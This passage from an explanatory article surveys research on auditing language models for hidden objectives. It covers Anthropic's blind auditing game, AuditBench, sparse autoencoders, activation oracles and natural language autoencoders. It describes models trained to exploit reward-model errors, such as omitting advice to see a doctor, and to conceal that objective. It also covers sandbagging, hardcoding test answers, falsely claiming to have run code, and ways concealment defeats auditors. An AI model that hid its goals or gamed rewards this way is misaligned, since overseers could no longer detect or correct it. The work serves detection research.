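Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the models have biases that tests of their answers miss. In the main text, they report that expertise scores varied with race and gender, while the complexity of the answers mostly did not. But in the caption to the same results, they report no significant differences for either attribute. The answers differed most clearly between users who said their income was high and those who said it was low, and an ordinary behavioural test would find that difference.

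They also used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks. Subtracting the expertise direction lowered Llama-3-8B's hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, but the candidates it normally rejected tended to have slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired. The direction can therefore change Llama's decisions even though Llama doesn't normally use it to make them. In all three models, neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender, so this test found no hidden bias that the behavioural results had missed.

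Even a clear difference in expertise scores would show only that the model encodes an association, not that it treats anyone unfairly. It would still justify testing the model in more realistic settings, because the models in Karvonen and Marks's study looked fair until the prompts named an employer.

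## A blind audit of a model with a planted objective

Nearly every internal method described so far starts from a bias that someone has already named, but an auditor examining a new model may not know which bias to look for. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group of researchers trained a model to pursue a particular objective, and four teams tried to identify it without being told what it was.

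### Planting the objective

Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to score well on a separate model, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people like. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot can raise its score by exploiting those mistakes instead of giving better answers.

The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One is that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lists another, that reward models penalise health answers that tell the user to see a doctor. A model that left out this advice to get a higher reward could seriously harm someone who asked for home remedies after vomiting blood for two days.

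They planted the objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, in three steps:

1. They trained it on invented documents, which described the 52 biases as the findings of an Oxford study.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and kept the other five out of this training.
3. They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way. Without this step, it readily said that it wanted a high score.

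The model also began to exploit the five biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting. For example, according to the documents, reward models rate a poem higher if it ends with a verse about the poem itself, and the model added such verses more often as it was trained on other biases. Anthropic argues that the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model was taught that reward models rate them highly, so the model must be trying to get high ratings from reward models.

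The model could instead have learned to do whatever the documents describe. To check, the researchers described a new preference in the prompt and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Sheshadri and colleagues report that training widened the gap between the model's responses in the two cases by 11 percentage points. The model therefore responds to reward models in particular, although other influences may also matter.

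### Four teams with different access

The teams knew only that something about the model might be wrong. After they had investigated freely, the organisers gave them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and list the biases.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. According to a reader's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, only two of those teams could use sparse autoencoders, and a fourth team could only prompt the model.

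| Team | Weights | Training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

Some of the auditors' methods needed only conversation with the model. The auditors noticed odd habits, such as putting chocolate in a sushi recipe, and its explanation, that this added depth of flavour, was vague. When they asked it to rate its personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a supposedly private note about what the model should remember not to mention, and had the model continue it. The continuation sometimes mentioned reward models.

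None of this gave them the full list of biases. All three winning teams got the list by finding the few training documents about reward models. They could then read the list or prompt the model for everything it had learned on the subject. The best team found the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher.

Sparse autoencoders weren't necessary, since Team 3 won without them. Anthropic calls access to the training data crucial and notes that the losing team had none. But that team also lacked the weights, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. A useful comparison would be a team with the weights and sparse autoencoders but no data. Anthropic acknowledges that four teams are too few to rank the methods. An AI agent can repeat an audit many times, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving one the same challenge.

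### How a sparse autoencoder works

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't label examples, and without labels there is no way to train a probe. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions from ordinary text, and the auditor looks through the dictionary afterwards. The standard procedure is:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations $x$ at one layer.
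2. Convert each activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, replacing any negative number with zero:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

3. Rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, with length 1:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

4. Adjust the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to reduce this loss over all the recorded activations:

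$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

5. For each feature, collect the passages where it is strongest and work out what they have in common.

The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network could rebuild the activation exactly from the first two, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 7 for the first option and 5 for the second, so training favors the single feature. If the third direction corresponds to a concept such as "recipes", a person can now interpret the activation.

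But the network can reduce the total loss further by lowering the strength from 5 to 4.5. The reconstruction error rises to 0.25, the penalty falls to 4.5, and the total loss is 4.75. Minimizing the loss therefore leads the network to underestimate how active each feature is. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduces a different architecture to reduce such distortions.

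### From a feature to a confirmation

The best team began by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features that became active. One feature was most active on training documents about errors in reward models. This led the team to hypothesize that the model's odd habits came from those errors, which they could check against the list of biases in the documents.

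The sparse autoencoder had worked as an index to the training data, though at first it seemed to reveal knowledge that the model was hiding. Anthropic then tried ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. A search with the same sentence found the documents about reward models just as well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so connecting them didn't require looking inside the model.

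The researchers then found a case where search failed. A search for documents similar to the omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But while the model wrote the recipe, some features about reward-model biases were active as well as the expected ones about cooking. The researchers could change whether the model added chocolate by switching the bias features on and off. This is better evidence for the value of looking inside the model than the winning team's result, because the auditor can connect an odd behaviour to its cause without having to guess the right query.

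In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the planted objective in more detail. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates what the layers compute, and traced how its features influenced one another and the answer. One feature represented the biases from the invented study and was active in all 100 of their short test conversations, whatever the subject. When they gave the model the same 100 messages without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one, a request for a poem.

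Because this feature is active in every conversation, its activity during an omelette recipe doesn't show that it had anything to do with the chocolate. The constant activity could still alert an auditor, since most assistants don't need to represent errors in reward models all the time. To find out what the feature does, the auditor has to intervene on it. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed it along with several related features.

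| Behaviour | Rewarded in training | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advises calling 911 after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urges the user to vote, after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |

These effects are large. Training never rewarded two of the three behaviours, which is what we would expect if the features represent a general tendency to please reward models. Suppressing other features that are active in every conversation would show how much of the drop comes from disrupting the assistant in general.

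Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly to that answer. Features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, contributed more strongly, without involving the bias features. Training had rewarded chocolate directly, and the model seems to have learned to suggest it out of habit as well as to score well with reward models.

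Lindsey and colleagues could still change the answer to "vegetables" by pushing the bias features in the negative direction. An auditor who saw only that result might conclude that these features were the main cause. But removing them would probably still leave chocolate in some recipes, because the habit can influence the answer without these features.

This analysis also depends on a stand-in that reproduces the model imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

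### What sparse autoencoders miss

Researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary against the model's true concepts, because nobody has a list of them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether the features were useful for detecting harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B, including requests disguised in ways the detector had not seen in training.

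An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using a single feature couldn't fit its training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the activations the autoencoder rebuilt than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

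The features did help the researchers spot flaws in their data, such as formatting differences that revealed which requests were harmful. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results from looking for such flaws with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders, and by December 2025 the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

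These results matter less for an audit like Anthropic's, because the winning probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, while the auditors had no examples of the objective because they didn't know what it was. Smith and colleagues name investigating mysterious behaviour as a promising use. The lost information is a more serious problem for an auditor, since a search that finds no suspicious feature may have missed something the dictionary left out.

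Another option is to go back to the model's own neurons, the individual units inside its layers. Researchers had largely given up on them because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looks instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

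*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Unlike autoencoder features, neurons need no extra training, and because they are parts of the model, no information is lost in reconstruction.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Part of their method compares each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning, so it requires a copy of the earlier model. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much like the features in Google DeepMind's tests. They also found that most methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove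 it.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from breaking models down into understandable parts towards work that should help with safety within 18 months.

### Repeating the experiment on Llama

Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and released the modified model for others to study. They reused the invented documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation. For each prompt, they generated several answers, counted how many biases each one exploited, and trained the model to prefer the answers that exploited the most. They then used Claude to question the model in many ways and trained the model not to reveal the objective.

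They also tried two tricks from the original study. In one, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training not to reveal its objective may not apply. In the other, it completes a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits biases it was never rewarded for | Yes | Yes |
| Favours a new preference more when a reward model holds it | Gap grew by 11 points | Small increase, statistically unclear |
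| Reveals the biases when writing the user's side | 1.2% of samples | Near zero |
| Reveals them in a third-person description | 11.4% of samples | Near zero |
| Has a feature linking the behaviours to the documents | Yes | Yes |

The second row weakens the claim that Llama has the same objective. Llama may exploit the biases in the documents without having learned to please reward models in general. The result also depended on the training method. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the high-scoring answers, it exploited the rewarded biases more than before and the held-out ones less. They suspect that some answers in the training data avoided the held-out biases and that the model learned to do the same.

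The internal result also needs qualifying. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that another company, Goodfire, had trained on the original Llama. The autoencoder in Anthropic's game had been trained on the invented documents, so it could have learned a feature for them. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the 20 features that were most active, across their training prompts, at the token that marks the assistant's turn. One of these was active on the invented documents and also when the model showed any of three planted biases, which were giving a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places and recommending a film.

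In the original Llama, however, this feature responds mainly to technical text such as chemistry terms, and also to text about machine learning, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning could easily have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the biases when they searched, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. They also didn't report switching the feature off, so they have shown that Llama encodes a link between the behaviours and the documents, but not that this link affects what it writes.

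### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

The planted objective in this game may be much easier to find than one that arises by accident. The model's training data included documents that explicitly described its biases. A reward model with a real flaw could teach a chatbot to exploit that flaw even if no document described it. Searching the training data would then turn up nothing, and the model might have no feature with a readable meaning. Anthropic concedes that auditors can't expect a small part of the data to explain all of a real model's problems.

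The auditors had other advantages. They knew that something might be wrong, the organisers showed them an example, and the model had dozens of strange habits that a user might notice within a few conversations. An accidental objective might affect only rare decisions that look reasonable individually, like the hiring decisions that changed with a candidate's name.

The main argument for planting an objective is that nobody can grade an audit without knowing the right answer. If auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing, they may be right or they may have missed something. If researchers planted the objective, they can tell whether the auditors missed it and can also identify false alarms.

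A planted behaviour can also be hard to find. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, auditors had to say which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. They classified only one model correctly using black-box methods and probes for deception, and two when they were allowed to fine-tune the models. Guessing would get two or three right on average. In the Llama replication, more thorough training in concealment also defeated tricks that had sometimes worked on Haiku.

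Planted objectives are not always easy to find, because the difficulty depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. But all three of Anthropic's successes relied on documents that a real model's training data might not contain. Auditors learn something about their tools when they fail to find a planted objective, but when they succeed, they still need to show that they could have done so without those documents.

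A later paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI agents with a tool that describes activations in words can uncover a planted objective without the training data. Anthropic has also released 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, some of which appear only in particular contexts, so that researchers can compare tools on more than one case.

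## Comparing audit tools on 56 models with planted behaviours

The teams in Anthropic's audit couldn't repeat it once they knew the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that starts each audit with no memory of previous ones, so they could run thousands of audits. This allowed them to compare tools that read a model's activations with tools that only exchange text with it.

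### The models and the investigator

The researchers chose 14 behaviours. Some are obvious, such as flattering the user in nearly every reply. Others appear only in certain conversations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user mentions specific legislation.

The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from about 6,000 conversations, many of which demonstrated the behaviour. Document-trained models learned from about 40,000 invented documents about an AI with the behaviour, much like the invented study in Anthropic's game. The researchers then trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger version of this training. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two strengths of concealment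 training produced 56 models.

Before concealment training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. After the stronger concealment training, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always talk to the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. It kept a log of its ideas, tested them and finished with up to ten descriptions of what the planted behaviour might be. Another model counted the audit as a success if any description was right. The agent audited each of the 56 models 16 times in each set-up, for a total of 11,648 audits.

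Allowing ten guesses raises the success rate a great deal. Suppose each guess had only a 4.5% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the ten was right would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.045)^{10} \approx 0.37$$

The investigator succeeded about that often with conversation alone. Its guesses weren't really independent, but the example shows that a 37% success rate doesn't require accurate guesses. A run can succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten, and the investigator isn't penalised for them. Someone auditing a real model would have to work out which of the ten to believe.

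The success rate also can't measure how often the investigator would report a planted behaviour in a model without one. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator's instructions included this information.

### Reading activations with a lens or an oracle

The simplest black-box tools gave the investigator other ways to get text from the target. The investigator could supply the first words of the target's answer, have the target write the user's side of a conversation, or have it continue plain text outside a conversation. It could also read the results of Petri, an automated tool that tests models in many scenarios. The first three methods also had a "scaffolded" version, in which the investigator gave a hint about what to explore, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the tool returned all of the target's responses.

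The white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering vector, the logit lens and activation oracles.

The logit lens takes the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for possible next tokens, and applies it to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\, h_\ell$$

Each row of $W_U$ corresponds to one token. Suppose a model has learned to hint at the word "moon" without ever writing it. If "moon" scores highly halfway through the network but the model then writes something else, the auditor has a clue to the hidden word. The lens gives only a list of tokens, so it is better suited to finding a secret word than a bias that takes a sentence to describe.

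An activation oracle gives its answers in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a model to answer questions about the original model's activations. To use it, an auditor:

1. Runs the target model on a prompt and records one or more activations, $v$.
2. Writes a question for the oracle, with a placeholder token for each recorded activation.
3. Adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder, early in the network, after rescaling it to the same length as $h$:

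$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

4. Lets the oracle answer the question as it would any other.

If $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. A recorded activation of (0, 2) becomes (0, 5) after rescaling, and adding it to $h$ gives (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle work on activations of any size.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. It learns to answer questions about instructions hidden from it, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and supply the words just before or after the recorded activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts this training with that of natural language autoencoders, which learn to write descriptions that a second model can use to rebuild the activation.

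Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 models that each hinted at a secret word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It beat the earlier white-box methods on all three kinds of secret tested, and matched or beat the best black-box method on two. But the researchers knew what kind of secret each model had and could ask for it directly, whereas the investigator in AuditBench did not know what kind of behaviour had been planted.

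### Which tools helped

The investigator found the planted behaviour in about 37% of audits using conversation alone. Two scaffolded tools raised the rate above 50%: one had the target write users' messages, and the other had it continue varied texts. None of the white-box tools did as well. The best of them, activation oracles, beat conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. White-box tools helped mainly with these models, which were the easiest to audit.

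These figures come from the first version of the study. Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in the data for the stronger concealment training. The error had caused some models to add a made-up user reply after their own answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The best black-box tool then reached 58%, and the scaffolded tools still outperformed the white-box ones.

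Looking inside a model helped most with the behaviour about AI regulation. In the first version, activation oracles raised the success rate on one set of models from 0% to 88%. The table gives later results for the same behaviour, again in a document-trained model with the weaker concealment training.

| Investigator's tool | Successful audits out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
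| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Varied prompts with the answer's first words supplied | 15 |
| Varied texts to continue | 15 |

The oracle did much better than conversation. But two black-box tools did about as well as the oracle, as a difference of one audit in 16 could easily be chance. An auditor who compared the oracle only with conversation would wrongly conclude that finding this behaviour required access to activations.

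The audits with the sparse autoencoder show how internal evidence can help. The tool listed features that were active while the target model answered general questions. Some of them concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, even though the questions had nothing to do with policy. The investigator therefore asked the model about various policies, found that it was sceptical of regulation only when the subject was AI, and reported that as the behaviour. The features had identified a topic, but the investigator still needed ordinary conversation to learn the model's attitude to it.

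The result was the opposite for a behaviour in which the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Conversation alone rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when a scaffolded tool had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained model and 14 of 16 audits of the transcript-trained model, both with the weaker concealment training.

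The white-box tools may have failed here because the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle always read activations from the same 50 prompts, mostly questions about hidden goals and secrets. A preference that depends on who the user is might not be active during any of them. The scaffolded tools could produce 100 new prompts on whatever subject the investigator suggested. AuditBench therefore compares white-box tools on fixed prompts with black-box tools on varied ones, which may explain some of the difference in their results. A fairer test would read activations while the target responds to the varied prompts.

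Black-box tools also can't find a difference that never appears in a model's outputs, however many prompts they use. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), which points out that this limit applies to any method that relies on outputs, compared a model with a version trained to assume that its user was female. Neither of the two methods it tested, one based on a language model and one on a sparse autoencoder, detected the assumption. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle did better than earlier white-box methods on models with a similar secret, though again the researchers knew to ask about gender.

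### Why the right evidence may not lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator, by having a language model check whether the tool's outputs contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but hardly helped in a real audit. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap comes from hindsight. The model that checked the evidence was told which behaviour the researchers had planted, while the investigator had to think of it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The connection is easy to see for someone who knows about the cheating, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding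 and didn't test whether the model wrote expected answers into its code.

Investigators sometimes failed to recognise a planted behaviour even when a tool's output described it plainly. Petri's summaries of another model described its planted behaviour, which was to become more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigators took this for sycophancy.

Investigators also neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the audits where the investigator had a tool for making the target continue plain text, it never used it. The scaffolded version reliably exposed some behaviours in document-trained models, but investigators with the basic version found those behaviours only about 15% of the time.

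Other tools misled investigators. After reading Petri's summaries, investigators questioned the target about a third as often as those without the tool. Half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that investigators without the tool almost never considered. Steering models towards honesty also misled investigators, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering by 11.

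These results probably understate what the tools can do, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and far stronger models now exist. A stronger investigator could also change the ranking. It could write its own varied prompts, so it would need the scaffolded tools less, and lists of features might become more useful by comparison.

### Success depends on how the behaviour got there

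The training method affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Investigators found an average of 51.3% of behaviours across the tools in document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% in transcript-trained models with the stronger training. On those harder models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

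Document-trained models are probably easier to audit because they were trained on explicit descriptions of the behaviour. When such a model continues plain text, it may produce another document like those in its training data, and the investigator can read the answer there. If a bias arose by accident, the training data might not include any documents describing it.

Nobody knows which of the 56 models a real one most resembles. An average over all of them assumes that the four kinds of training are equally common, which was a choice about the benchmark and not a fact about the world. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is as likely as not to have a hidden behaviour, and can recognise a correct guess. One audit finds nothing. If such audits find a share $d$ of hidden behaviours, the probability that the model has one is now

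$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{1 - d}{2 - d}$$

With $d$ = 51.3%, the probability falls from 50% to about 33%. With $d$ = 22.2%, it falls only to about 44%, so the auditor has learned very little. An auditor who doesn't know the model's history can't tell which value of $d$ applies.

Repeating the audit helps less than it seems to, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others and repeated audits will mostly miss the same ones. If every behaviour had a 37% chance of discovery in each audit, five audits would find about 90% of them. But only one of the 16 audits that used conversation alone found the opposition to AI regulation, and at that rate five more would have about a 28% chance of finding it.

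### Better tools on the same benchmark

One reader of the *AuditBench* post on LessWrong called the results "a meaningful negative update" on using interpretability for auditing. The reader had expected the concealment training, which targeted questioning, to weaken white-box tools much less than black-box ones. Another reader agreed, but thought the results counted mainly against current tools, because researchers had explored only a small part of what might be possible.

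Later work on honesty steering supports the second reader. AuditBench's honesty vector came from a single question with one honest and one dishonest answer. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fitted theirs on 50 scenarios in which a model either admitted or hid a mistake. They also edited only the tokens that fell on the dishonest side of a threshold $m$. In one version, the edit reflects an activation across the threshold along the honesty direction $u$, which has length 1:

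$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - h^\top u)\,u \quad \text{if } h^\top u < m$$

With $m = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, an activation at position 2 moves to 8, one at 4.5 moves only to 5.5, and one at 6 stays put.

This roughly doubled the discovery rate on document-trained models, from a little over 40% without steering to between 83% and 91%. The original honesty vector had slightly lowered the rate. So a white-box tool that looked useless in the first comparison may have been a poor version of that tool. Herbster and colleagues didn't test the transcript-trained models, which are harder to audit. A higher discovery rate also doesn't show that steered models have stopped making false confessions.

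Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried training models to report their own behaviour in *Introspection Adapters*. They made roughly 600 variants of Llama, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, on all of them. The goal was for a variant with the adapter attached to describe its behaviour when asked what is unusual about it. They then attached the adapter to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it.

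The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of audits with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. This comparison used figures from before the correction, and the best black-box tool later reached 58%. The adapter's lead may therefore be very small, although its own score might also differ on the corrected models.

The adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This result is less impressive because the adapter also often reports behaviours from its training that the audited model doesn't have. An auditor who doesn't know the answer has to pick out the correct description from the false ones.

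Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the Llama copy of Anthropic's planted model. Over 100 questions, the model's answers acknowledged 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. They never mentioned the objective behind those behaviours, which was to please reward models.

The method also works best when the auditor has a copy of the model from before it acquired the behaviour. For two behaviours, Shenoy and colleagues trained another adapter on a model that already had the behaviour. The rate of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. A company can keep earlier copies of its own models, but an outside auditor may not have access to them.

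Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, improved this kind of adapter by adding mixtures of existing variants to its training set. They made each mixture by averaging the weights of two variants, so that it had some of both behaviours. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, took a different approach, based on how easily a model learns a behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on blatant examples while allowing only a small fraction $p$ of the trainable weights to change, then compared the result with fine-tuning all of them:

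$$R = \frac{\text{strength of the behaviour after training a fraction } p}{\text{strength after training all the weights}}$$

A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it openly, so its $R$ should be higher. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unmodified Qwen3-14B they were based on, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviours rather than exact matches. For the model that opposed AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment of AI. The researchers chose these seven models because they showed their behaviours clearly, so the result may not hold for subtler behaviours.

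They also tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, but an earlier team needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. With 5% of the weights trained, $R$ was 0.64 for these false claims. It was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had failed to trigger.

Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with other tools in a realistic audit. The method requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour first, so it might be most useful after an investigation like those in AuditBench, to test which of the ten guesses describe something the model already tends to do.

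## Reading a production model's activations in plain language

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, before releasing it. Nobody had deliberately planted a behaviour in the model, so auditors had no known cause to check their explanations of its behaviour against. For example, the researchers had only vague ideas about why an early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or Arabic.

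Researchers used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into short passages of text, to generate better hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method, also checked several of its findings in other ways. These checks are important because the passages often contain false statements.

### From an activation to text and back

Unlike an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder doesn't learn from questions with known answers. It consists of two models, a verbaliser that describes an activation and a reconstructor that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training repeats these steps:

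1. Run the target model on ordinary text, record an activation $h$ at one layer, and rescale it to length 1.
2. Give the activation to the verbaliser, which is a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbaliser replies with four or five snippets of text, called an explanation.
3. Give only the explanation to the reconstructor, another copy of the target model without the later layers. It produces a new list of numbers, $\hat{h}$.
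4. Measure the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce that distance, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour explanations that lead to small distances.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the average error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

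$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\right], \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and using the explanations reduces it to 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has not been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these descriptions before starting the steps above. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final figure. The explanations therefore begin as imitations of Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about another model's processing, and the researchers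 acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The loss rewards text for letting the reconstructor reproduce the activations, not for being true, so false or meaningless text might also score well.

The explanations may contain a private code, in which words carry information unrelated to their ordinary meaning. When the researchers skipped the training on Opus 4.5's descriptions, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. The researchers checked the finished autoencoders for a code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

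False details are a bigger problem. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text didn't mention. A wrong title can still help the reconstructor, since it points to Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, but losing an on-topic false claim hurt more than losing an unrelated false claim. These differences were too noisy to be used to judge whether a particular claim was true.

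The share of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved, so a higher FVE is no reason to trust an individual sentence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes, which are right more often than specific details. They also put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Both rules are based on claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. The rules may not hold for claims about what the model suspected or intended, which can't be checked that way.

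### Tracing odd behaviour in Claude

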